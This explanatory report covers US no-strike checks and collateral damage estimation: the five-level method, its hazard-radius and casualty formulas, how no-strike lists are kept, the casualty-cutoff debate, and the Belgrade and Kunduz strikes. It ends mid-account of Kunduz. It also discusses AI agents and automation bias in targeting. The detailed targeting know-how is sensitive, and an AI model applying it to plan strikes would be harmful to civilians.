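# Automating collateral damage estimates and no-strike checks in AI-assisted targeting

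## What are these checks, and where do they come in the path to a strike?

US forces use no-strike checks and collateral damage estimates (CDEs) before an attack to limit harm to civilians. In a no-strike check, staff compare a proposed target with a record of places they may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. In a CDE, they forecast the harm a strike may do to civilians and civilian objects near the target. For a planned strike, intelligence analysts and weapons specialists do both at a headquarters, using databases, satellite images and software, before a pilot or missile crew receives an order.

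The checks are based on three duties in the law of war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, restates them. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), sets the rules for the checks. Both documents are several years old, and current practice may differ in detail.

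### A planned target

Suppose an analyst believes that an enemy army keeps rockets in a warehouse, and that a clinic stands across the road. The analyst nominates the warehouse as a possible target and opens an electronic folder for it. The folder carries the building's number in the target database, which is the authoritative US record of facilities from which staff develop targets. Colleagues then record in the folder what the building is for, how much the enemy depends on it, which parts an attack would have to damage, and the exact coordinates for a weapon to hit. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), an internal Pentagon briefing, reduces each review to a plain question, such as "Is this target developed?" or "Does the intelligence support?"

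Intelligence agencies may next vet the target by reviewing whether the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. Accounts differ on how regularly they do so. In the 2009 briefing, the agencies vote on each target. The targeting manual discussed in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* also treats vetting as a stage targets must pass, and the folder must already contain at least minimal notes on collateral damage when vetting begins. In the 2018 doctrine, however, vetting is optional, so a target may come up for approval without it. A commander asks for vetting when staff run a high risk of misreading what a target is, or when the target may serve civilians as well as the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that vetting everything would overload the agencies and leave them less time for the risky cases. The agencies' replies inform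 the commander but cannot block a strike.

In the next step, validation, a board confirms that attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when US forces may use force. The warehouse then goes on one of two lists of valid targets. The joint target list holds targets that forces may attack without special conditions, and the restricted target list (RTL) holds those they may attack only under stated conditions or with special approval. For example, a planner may have to consult a particular agency first or avoid using cluster munitions.

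Unlike the target lists, the no-strike list (NSL) names places that forces may not attack unless a commander formally changes their status. Staff compare it with the target lists whenever any of the lists changes, and check the target against the latest version before the attack, to make sure that the warehouse is not itself a protected place. They also use it to find protected places near the target. The clinic's place on the NSL makes it a collateral object, meaning a civilian or protected structure or person near the target that the weapon could harm. The listing does not make the warehouse immune from attack.

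Specialists called weaponeers now work out which munition, and how many, would do the required damage, based on the size and hardness of the building and the height, range and angle of delivery. An analyst prepares a CDE for each weapon being considered. The analyst marks out the collateral hazard area, the ground around the aimpoint within which that weapon could harm collateral objects, and checks whether the clinic is inside it. If the clinic is outside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next of five increasingly detailed levels and looks for ways to shrink the area. For example, a delayed fuse might let the bomb bury itself before it explodes, or the analyst might move the aimpoint to the far end of the warehouse. Such changes can also leave the rockets intact, so the analyst has to agree on them with the weaponeer.

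A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and reviews both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces to them. The commander then decides whether to approve, change or reject a draft list of targets ranked by priority.

Under the 2015 instruction, the rules for an operation may include a non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV). If a strike is expected to cause more civilian casualties than this number, a higher authority must approve it. The highest cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. According to Defense Daily, an NCV has limited some commanders in the field who wanted to carry out an airstrike. Sarah Holewinski, who directed the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, has argued that without a number of this kind, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they would accept. The Pentagon responds that its estimates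 are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method. Whatever the threshold, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

After approval, the unit that will carry out the strike still plans it in detail. If it becomes clear that the warehouse is no longer a military objective, commanders must cancel or suspend the attack. The stages described here can overlap, since doctrine allows staff to work on several at once.

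### A target that appears suddenly

Unlike a warehouse, a rocket launcher on a truck may be within reach only briefly. Against such targets, US forces use dynamic targeting, which usually deals with the current 24 hours of operations and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the checking happens in the "target" step, when staff validate the target, apply the restrictions in the no-strike list and restricted target list, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain a decision. They may begin these tasks while others are still locating the launcher. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can take a strike from detection to assessment by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process.

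Formally, all the checks still apply to a fleeting target. Staff must still check it against the no-strike list, and the general intelligence standards are the same, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the intelligence may be less detailed than for a planned target.

The estimate changes more when time is short. A certified analyst at a headquarters normally prepares it, but a soldier who directs aircraft from the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew may do it instead, typically giving their answer by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this field CDE a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want at least one certified analyst among the people who approve it, and they do not usually authorise its users to attempt the fourth of the five levels. A building can also lose its protection under the NSL faster. If intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for military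 purposes and the need to strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it, forces may attack without first moving it to a target list.

Faster software can therefore help most when time is short, which is also when people are least likely to catch its mistakes.

### Looking up, calculating and judging

The US method centres on five questions that someone must answer before any attack. They call for different kinds of work.

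| Question | Work it mostly requires |
|---|---|
| Has someone positively identified the target? | Judging evidence from sensors and intelligence |
| Are there protected or collateral objects within the weapon's range of effects? | Looking up known sites and calculating distances; judging what unlisted buildings are |
| Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? | Calculating the effects; judging whether the mission would still succeed |
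| If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? | Calculating, from partly uncertain inputs |
| Is the harm excessive for the advantage gained, and must a higher commander decide? | Judging the harm; looking up who has authority to approve it |

Looking up records is the easiest part to automate. Facilities in the target database carry codes for their function, so a program can find every recorded hospital in a district and compare them with a list of targets. It cannot discover by searching alone that a record is wrong. Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia write in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, that faulty historical data appears to explain the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

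Calculation also suits software, because two trained analysts given the same weapon, aimpoint and map should draw the same hazard area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as simple and repeatable, with or without an automated tool. The casualty figure is less reliable. Analysts compute it from the affected area of each building, the estimated density of people there and a multiplier for the weapon's effect, but according to the Joint Staff briefing, nobody can predict precisely which civilians will be present. The figure can therefore be far off even when a computer does the arithmetic correctly.

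The checks require judgement where records and formulas do not settle the answer. An analyst has to decide from an image whether an unlisted building is a home or an empty shed. A commander has to decide whether a power station that serves both an army and a city is a lawful target, whether a smaller bomb would be enough, and whether the predicted deaths would be excessive. A program can display the relevant facts, but the answer also depends on how much weight someone gives them.

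Language models make this division harder to see. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling other software and using the results to choose what to do next. For the warehouse, an agent might query the target database, send the coordinates to a CDE program, find the clinic in the results, request a second calculation with a different fuse and draft a summary for the commander. Other programs would do the searching and arithmetic, but the agent would choose what to search for and when to stop, which involves judgement. It could also write about proportionality as fluently as it reports the distance to the clinic. The three kinds of work differ greatly in how easily they can be automated, so good results in searching a list are not evidence that a system can judge what the list leaves out.

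Some people expect automation to make the checks more reliable because staff in a hurry can skip a comparison, use an old copy of a list, or settle for a rough estimate given by voice. Software could run every comparison on every target, repeat it whenever a list changes, and analyze a sudden strike more nearly as thoroughly as a planned one.

Others expect automation to turn the checks into a formality for the person who approves the result. If targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them, each with a finished estimate and a clear result from the NSL, that person may simply sign off on them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make this more likely. The three RUSI researchers say the US military has AI-enabled tools for collateral damage estimates, among other tasks, on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built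 platform that US commands use to combine intelligence, develop targets and plan strikes. They warn that when people and machines work at such different speeds, technology may end up "driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

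## How does the US method estimate collateral damage?

To prepare a CDE, an analyst follows the collateral damage methodology (CDM), a five-level procedure set out in an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2009 and 2015 editions of the instruction are public and have the same five levels and casualty formula. Little is known about the later editions. Version C is classified, although the Pentagon told Defense Daily that this version removed the casualty cutoff. Version D followed in May 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a version E from July 2024. The school, which trains US targeting staff, still teaches the five levels, but the numbers in the tables and some of the rules may have changed.

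The levels follow the method's five questions. At level 1, the analyst confirms that someone has identified the target and checks what is near it. At levels 2 to 4, the analyst tests whether a different weapon or method would spare what is nearby. Level 5 covers how many casualties to expect and who must approve the strike.

At the first four levels, the analyst mainly compares the distance to the nearest collateral object with the reach of the weapon's harmful effects. If the object is too close, the result is "high" rather than "low", and the analyst moves to the next level. Each further level restricts how the crew may attack. These restrictions shrink the collateral hazard area, which makes people nearby safer, but they also make the strike harder to carry out.

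### Drawing the hazard area

The US method takes the reach of each weapon from tables of "collateral effects radii". A joint technical group on munitions produces the tables from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and keeps them on a classified network. Each radius accounts for how far the warhead's blast, fragments or debris reach, and for the possibility that the weapon misses.

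To allow for a miss, the group combines two errors. The delivery error is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of the weapons should land. The target location error is the distance within which the target's true position should lie 90 percent of the time. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

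Errors of 6 and 8 metres would combine to 10 metres rather than 14, because two independent errors are seldom both at their worst in the same direction. The group rounds the final radii up, which makes them simpler to use and adds a margin of safety.

For a single aimpoint, the analyst draws a circle with this radius. For a whole building or compound, the analyst measures the radius outward from its outline, which gives a larger area.

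People just outside the hazard area can still be seriously wounded. At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff place the area's edge where a person has a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound, one that needs treatment at a medical facility. They assume the person is standing unprotected, in a summer uniform, on open rolling ground. If 20 people stood just beyond the edge, the expected number of serious wounds could be almost two, and the collateral damage estimate would still be "low".

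Level 4 uses a different test because it assumes that civilians are indoors, where collapsing walls and debris cause most of the harm. Its limit is the distance at which blast would do almost no damage to a building. The instruction defines this threshold inconsistently, as both less than 1 percent damage and a less than 1 percent probability of damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although forces have seen such debris pose a significant danger to civilians.

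### Levels 1 to 4

In the example of the warehouse with a clinic across the road, suppose the clinic's nearest wall is 50 metres from the aimpoint and planners want to use a guided bomb. The radii in this table are invented because the real ones are not public.

| Level | Radius | If the result is "low", the crew may use | Result for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 m | Almost any conventional weapon | High |
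| 2 | 400 m | Any guided weapon except cluster weapons | High |
| 3 | 250 m, or 90 m with a delayed fuse | The chosen guided warhead, or one with a smaller radius | High |
| 4 | 40 m | The same warhead or one with a smaller radius, with a delayed fuse | Low |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. If either condition is not met, the process stops. In the 2009 edition, the opening question was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID means positive identification. The 2015 edition changed it to whether identification has taken place, because identifying the target is not mainly the analyst's job. Both editions note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The calculation largely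 does not address this cause, since an accurate damage radius does not protect people in a building wrongly identified as the target.

The analyst then outlines the target, draws the level 1 area and searches it for collateral objects. Some are on the NSL, but the analyst also has to search images for objects that the list lacks, and may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building with no roof. The 2009 rules required images less than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing seemed to have changed. Under the 2015 rules, an analyst can work without images that recent but must present the added risk to the commander.

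Some targets need a casualty estimate even if nothing stands near them. These include dual-use targets, which serve civilians as well as the military, and targets that could release a toxic plume, a flood or an uncontrollable fire. For a chemical plant, for example, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the plume, and the analyst adds the resulting casualty figure at level 5. If the hazard is a neighbouring building rather than the target, the analyst first looks for a way to attack that would spare the building.

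Level 2 applies only to guided weapons. Its table has one radius for cluster weapons and one for all the others, each based on the largest radius in its class, so the analyst can use it before anyone has picked a warhead. If the aimpoints are also undecided, the analyst can measure from the target's outline. Unguided bombs and artillery skip this level. The 2009 edition required a separate test of whether the target was big enough for such inaccurate weapons, but the 2015 edition dropped that test.

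At level 3 the analyst considers a particular warhead and fuse. A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments a long way. With a delayed fuse, it can explode underground or inside the target. The soil or walls then absorb most of the fragments, and debris becomes the main danger, which usually allows a smaller radius. If the clinic is still too close, the analyst goes on to level 4. If the delay would prevent the bomb from having the intended effect, the analyst generally skips to level 5. An outdoor collateral object inside the area, such as a cemetery or a group of tents, also leads to a casualty estimate, because people there have no walls to protect them.

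At Level 4, the analyst also accounts for how the neighbouring buildings are constructed. The table lists a radius for each combination of warhead and building type, with an average for buildings of unknown type. If the buildings differ, the analyst can work from the nearest one, the weakest one or each separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this choice can raise or lower the later casualty estimate, and require the analyst to tell the commander about the assumptions.

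A guided bomb normally has to explode inside the target or below ground to qualify for level 4. Artillery shells cannot penetrate the ground before exploding, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend fuses that burst them in the air. This reduces the danger to buildings but increases it for anyone outside. The Joint Chiefs strongly discourage using either artillery or unguided bombs at this level.

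The direction of attack matters too, because most fragments fly forward from the point of impact. In 2009 a level 4 result restricted the direction from which a guided bomb could arrive. By 2015 the restriction had become an optional recommendation.

In the example, the clinic is outside the 40-metre radius, so the result is "low" as long as the crew uses a delayed fuse and either the chosen warhead or one with a smaller radius. If the clinic were 30 metres away, the analyst could move the aimpoint or check whether another building would shield it. If neither worked, the analyst would have to estimate casualties.

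### Level 5: the casualty estimate

At level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet with a line for each affected building or outdoor area. The formula is:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst calculates a building's affected area by multiplying its length, its width, its number of floors, and the share of the building inside the hazard area. The analyst rounds that share to the nearest 5 percent.

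The analyst takes population density from a table that the regional command is responsible for. It lists types of place, such as village houses, schools, hospitals, warehouses and stadiums, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If the command has better information about a particular building, for example from watching who comes and goes, the analyst can use that instead.

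The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, and it is set at either 1.0 or 0.25. The analyst uses 1.0 for outdoor areas, dual-use targets and any building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius. The analyst uses 0.25 for a building that reaches only the outer half, because its walls offer some protection.

Suppose that a small office building also stands near the warehouse. It has one floor of 400 square metres, half of which lies inside the hazard area, and it holds 4 people per 100 square metres by day and 1 by night. The affected half therefore holds 8 people by day and 2 by night. In the instruction's units, the affected floor is 2,152.8 square feet, with about 3.716 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.929 by night.

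The result now depends on how close the building is. Suppose the building is 10 metres wide and 40 metres long, with one end facing the aimpoint, and the hazard radius is again 40 metres. If the nearest wall is 20.5 metres from the aimpoint, only the outer half of the radius reaches the building and the factor is 0.25. The estimate is 2 casualties by day and 0.5 by night, which the analyst rounds up to 1. If the wall is 19.5 metres away, the factor is 1.0 and the estimate is 8 by day and 2 by night. Moving the aimpoint one metre closer quadruples the daytime estimate, although the number of people in danger hardly changes.

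| Change to the example | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| None (nearest wall at 20.5 m, factor 0.25) | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest wall at 19.5 m (factor 1.0) | 8 | 2 |
| Two floors instead of one | 4 | 1 |
| The whole building inside the outer half of a larger hazard area | 4 | 1 |
| Ten times as many people as the table assumes | 20 | 5 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result before rounding. An analyst can measure a building from images, and choosing the wrong casualty factor changes the result by a factor of four at most, but the error in the number of people inside has no such limit. If families were sheltering in the office, the real density could be ten times the table's value, and the calculation would not show it. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting official who now advises the Dutch civilian protection organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that he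 and his colleagues used historical census figures for Iraq in 2003. He is sure the data was very old, which gave the models a built-in bias.

For dual-use targets, the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence gives a more specific picture. Without that intelligence, analysts using the 2009 rules counted everyone in the building. Under the 2015 rules, they count only people in the part within the hazard area, so the same strike on a large power station could have a much lower estimate.

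Finally, the analyst adds up the lines, any involuntary human shields, and any casualties from a plume or flood, then rounds up to a whole number. The total includes injuries as well as deaths, so an estimate of 8 is not a forecast of 8 deaths.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as conservative, and the rounded-up radii support that description. But they also list several things the method does not count, and most of these omissions would make an estimate too low.

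The US method leaves out people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as passing drivers or pedestrians. It assumes weapons work as designed. It also ignores secondary explosions, a limit that the 2015 edition added to the list. This is a serious gap for the warehouse, because the rockets inside could explode and do far more damage than the bomb.

A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how large the effect can be. According to a Pentagon report cited by Defense Daily, a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside.

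Terrain can also make the radii too small. The tables assume rolling ground and soft soil, and a weapon's effects can reach much further on flat, open ground. Deserts, jungles and hard soil may also change these effects.

The method does not cover nuclear weapons or the individual rounds that artillery crews fire to mark a target or adjust their aim. Forces do not need a CDE for tank guns, machine guns or aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, because the danger to civilians comes from where the rounds scatter rather than from the size of each explosion. For cluster munitions and some extended-range artillery, the method stops at level 3.

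The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". They also call estimates "perishable", since a figure based on who was in a building yesterday may be wrong today. Cautious radii allow for uncertainty about the weapon, but they do little to account for people the analyst does not know are there.

### The casualty cutoff and who approves a strike

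Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared the casualty estimate with the operation's cutoff, the NCV. An estimate at or below the NCV was "low". The analyst could also get a "low" estimate by restricting the time of the attack. In the original office example, with an NCV of 1, the crew could strike at night but not by day.

If the estimate was above the NCV at every available time, the final result was "high", which was possible only at level 5. The strike then needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that power. They also set the NCV through the rules of engagement. If they had not set one, regional commanders could set their own thresholds. Other dangers, such as weapon effects that would cross a border or serious political consequences, could mean that a target needed approval from the Secretary or the President even if the casualty estimate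 was low.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped to run the campaign against Islamic State, traces the cutoff to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house with four other people. A military lawyer objected that the four might be civilians, and Omar escaped. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. By Gersten's account, the aim was partly to let commanders answer such objections and strike, although critics of the cutoff's removal describe the number as a protection for civilians.

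During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 civilian casualties. It later varied with the importance of the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For most targets, the limit was zero during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

Gersten recalls asking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the limit and go as high as 15, and says Austin left the decision to him every time. This is one officer's memory, but it suggests that strikes above the limit did not always receive much scrutiny, and that when time was short the higher approval could be just a phone call.

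The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, disagrees. He says there is strong evidence that civilians fare better when the NCV is lower, and he shares Holewinski's view that a number makes commanders consider civilian deaths. Garlasco thinks the NCV served little purpose, because the Pentagon does not check its estimates against actual deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a limit of zero gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

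Garlasco's objection is strong if the NCV is supposed to measure acceptable harm, because a limit is only as reliable as the estimates it is applied to. The objection is weaker if the NCV is meant to make a senior officer review the riskiest strikes, since even a rough estimate can flag those strikes. Gersten's account is a stronger objection to that second use, because it suggests that the senior officer did not always look closely.

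The public rules no longer show what separates "low" from "high" at level 5. Analysts still learn to produce the casualty figure, but the benchmark commanders now compare it with is not public.

### What analysts still learn to do

The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course lasts five days and takes about 40 hours, including preparation and private study. Students have lessons on weapons, the no-strike process and each of the five levels. The longest lesson, at three hours, is on the casualty estimate. Students also learn to produce estimates through 28 practical exercises. Schools run by the US armed services, NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

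Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam. They have 90 minutes for the practical if they use an electronic format or worksheet, or 105 with a calculator. Anyone who fails either exam has to repeat the whole course before trying again.

The course includes an hour on automated CDE software after the exams. This hour is not tested or required for qualification because the schools differ in the software they can run. Students therefore qualify by showing that they understand the method, even if they cannot operate the software they may later use every day.

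Under the 2015 rules, analysts who pass the course can work on real strikes only after their unit certifies that they can use its tools and have made accurate estimates under a certified colleague's supervision. Analysts who support a regional command must also learn its targeting policies and rules of engagement. Anyone who does not prepare an estimate for 12 months must be recertified. That rule does not distinguish between estimates worked out by hand and those produced with software, so analysts could stay certified while losing practice in the manual method, which they would need to catch the software's mistakes.

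## How is a no-strike list built, kept current and checked?

A collateral damage estimate covers only the places an analyst knows about, and analysts learn about many of them from the no-strike list (NSL). Each regional command keeps an NSL for the countries where it has operations or war plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the regional commander responsible for approving the list, and recommend that one person, the no-strike coordinator, manage it.

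Staff make a first draft by searching a country's records in the target database for a standard set of function codes, such as 43410 for hospitals and 77612 for mosques. They then add or remove entries to suit the operation. The search will miss a school that used to be a barracks if nobody has changed its code.

### Which places are on the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity.

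| Category | Places |
|---|---|
| I (most sensitive) | Embassies and other diplomatic property; religious, cultural and historical sites, including cemeteries; property of bodies such as the United Nations and the Red Cross; civilian and military medical facilities; schools, universities and nurseries; refugee camps; prisons and prisoner-of-war camps; plants that could release toxic chemicals; dams and dikes that could flood civilian areas; sites that support human spaceflight |
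| II (less sensitive) | Homes and hotels; stadiums, theatres, parks and markets; civilian power, water and transport; police and fire stations; banks; food storage and processing |

The standard search covers mostly Category I. Commands can add other types of places, but an ordinary apartment block may not be on the no-strike list (NSL), even though the law protects the civilians in it. An empty NSL result therefore doesn't rule out civilians nearby, which is one reason analysts also search images for collateral objects.

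### How a place gets onto the list

Suppose the clinic across the road from the warehouse has just opened. Someone has to notice it, establish what it is and nominate it for the list. The nomination should give its name, function, coordinates and outline, and, if known, its working hours and the number of people there. Two offices of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the target database, research such places. One covers medical sites and the other covers embassies, schools, and religious, cultural and humanitarian sites.

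The nomination goes to the organisation responsible for that type of record, which confirms the function code. DIA also looks for common errors, such as coordinates that mark only the centre of a city, or two identification numbers for one building. If a place is in danger, the command may list it first and confirm the details afterwards.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want protected places located as accurately as targets. They warn that coordinates taken from coarser satellite images are not good enough for automated CDE programs. In the earlier example, the clinic was 50 metres from the aimpoint and the level 4 radius was 40 metres. If the clinic's recorded position were off by 15 metres and it were really 35 metres away, the estimate would be "low" when it should be "high".

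Staff consult military lawyers, allied liaison officers and others before the commander approves the list. The command then distributes it, mainly through the target database, and sends it by email or other means to allied units without database access. Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, because someone has already verified the original entries. This saves work, but a clinic verified three years ago may since have closed or moved.

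If a command already has target lists, analysts use them to decide where to look for protected places first. Without target lists or other designated areas of interest, they start with the national capital, then cover regional capitals, then large cities, and leave towns of under 20,000 people until last. In their 2009 rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also warned commands that records might be less detailed for countries outside the main intelligence priorities. The no-strike list is therefore likely to be weakest in small towns and in countries where no fighting was expected.

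### Reports from aid organisations

Aid organisations can report where they work so that forces avoid those places. An organisation without access to the target database has to give its details to the no-strike coordinator or another official, who enters them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect some of these reports to arrive by fax, phone or email, or in person. The Joint Chiefs also tell commands to stay in active contact with outside groups, because the information may otherwise be incomplete or hard to verify.

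An organisation's report of its location can fail to reach the people planning a strike. The organisation might give a street address without coordinates, or move without telling anyone. An official might leave the message in an inbox or enter the wrong code. Even after the command updates the list, an allied unit may still be using an old copy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require anyone to tell the organisation whether its site is on the list, so it may not learn of a mistake in time to correct it.

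Mobile teams are harder to protect with a no-strike list. The guidelines for automatically generating the list cover only records with geographic coordinates, and staff may have to enter people and organisations by hand. A clinic run from a truck may also have moved by the time its entry reaches a pilot.

### Losing and regaining protection

A protected place can become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a school. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may change its status. Staff then add a second record with a military code, note the date and reason for the change, and move the place from the no-strike list to a target list. For a dual-use building, they add a remark to its existing record instead. The Geneva Conventions give hospitals an extra safeguard, as they lose protection only after the attacker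 has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and it has gone unheeded.

The original protected code stays in the database beside the military one. A program that searches only for protected codes could put the school back on the NSL, while one that searches for military codes would treat it as a target. To classify the school correctly, a program has to consider the commander's decision as well as the codes.

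The rules give much less detail on how a place regains protection. A command may strike it while the military code or dual-use remark is in effect, so someone has to notice that the military use has ended and change the record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews but set no interval. If a place shows no sign of returning to its original function after 12 months, they advise commands to have the protected record removed, leaving only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep reviewing the place after that. But if pupils returned to a school in the fourteenth month, a search for schools would not find the building until someone listed it as a school again.

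### Why restricted targets need a different check

Forces may not attack anything on the no-strike list (NSL), but they may attack a target on the restricted target list (RTL) if they meet the conditions attached to it. Each RTL entry records the restriction, who asked for it and why, and who can approve a strike. A target may be restricted for political or environmental reasons, for example, or because the intelligence it provides is worth more than destroying it.

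Someone checking the RTL therefore has to compare the restriction with the planned attack. If the entry rules out cluster munitions, the check must include the choice of weapon. If it requires a particular officer's approval, a program has to find out whether that officer has given it.

The NSL also needs a wider search, which takes in the target's surroundings, whereas an RTL entry applies only to the target it names.

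The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the no-strike list to be kept separate from the restricted target list. If software showed the same warning for both, planners might start to treat a hospital as a target that needs one more signature. Software that blocked both would stop lawful attacks on restricted targets and give staff a reason to work around the block.

When a military base contains a protected place, such as a clinic, the base goes on a target list and the clinic on the no-strike list, but the two may share an identification number. Staff tell them apart by function code, by a suffix to the number and often by name. A program that compared only the main number could confuse the clinic with the base.

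### The database behind the lists

The current target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates and could not store everything that forces needed. Hundreds of other military systems connect to it, so an error in one record can spread widely.

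DIA began work in 2018 on a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). It is meant to take in far more data, including public information, and to automate much of the updating. GAO identified several risks, including one from wider editing rights. Under MIDB, only certain organisations may change records on a given subject, but DIA planned to let anyone in defence intelligence do so in MARS. An analyst who saw that a barracks had become a school could then correct the record directly, but a careless edit could remove a real school's protection. It was unclear how DIA would check so many changes in time.

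The technology for automating the updates was immature, and analysts might not be able to understand how it reached its results. Other systems would also need changes to use MARS fully. The Joint Staff expected the changes to three targeting systems alone to cost $155 million. Future users told GAO that they did not know how DIA was using their feedback. GAO recommended a comprehensive plan for consulting them, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed.

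Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported that DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026, about a year later than planned. In Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, Katherine Bukolt, who led the programme, gave the date as early 2026 and said MIDB would then be retired. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation published after the Minab school strike, described the move to MARS as years behind schedule. It also reported that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

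### Belgrade, 1999: the embassy at its old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists (Intel Today, *On This Day — USAF Bombs Chinese Embassy in Belgrade (May 7 1999)*, 2022). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

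An intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates. None of the three available maps showed the building, so the officer estimated its position with a method meant for land navigation. That method gives only an approximate location, and the coordinates it produced were the embassy's.

Staff then searched several databases for protected places near those coordinates. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that included it still gave the old address, about four miles away. The search found nothing, and the collateral damage assessments reported no sensitive sites in the area. Satellite images showed no flags or other signs of an embassy.

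Later reviews at US European Command and the Joint Staff also missed the mistake, because reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that contained the same error. Some US officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building, though not that it was an embassy. He telephoned the task force in Naples with his concern three days before the attack and raised it again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way.

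The databases listed the embassy, but at the wrong location. Tenet said that a correct record would have exposed the officer's mistake. He said the databases were neglected because they existed "to catalog targets not non-targets" and because their upkeep was often the first work cut when resources were short. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre (1999), judged the idea of the no-strike system sound but the system itself inadequate, because staff did not keep its databases up to date.

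Hamre also said that this was the only one of more than 900 targets that staff had placed in the wrong building. That is a low rate, but it counts only errors that led to a strike. Many other protected places could have had wrong records that went unnoticed because nobody aimed at them.

After the bombing, the CIA said that US agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and that in future wars they would ask other governments where their buildings were. The DIA and the government's mapping agency also set up a faster way to make urgent updates. These steps addressed the main failure, but they still depended on one person reporting a change and another entering it.

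### Kunduz, 2015: a listed hospital

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people, including 14 of the organisation's staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). The hospital was on the US no-strike list.

Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a different building, which the Taliban occupied, and a US special forces team supported the request. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports the military inquiry's findings on how the safeguards failed. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and the crew was not properly prepared. On the way, a communications system failed, so the crew could not exchange information with several headquarters.

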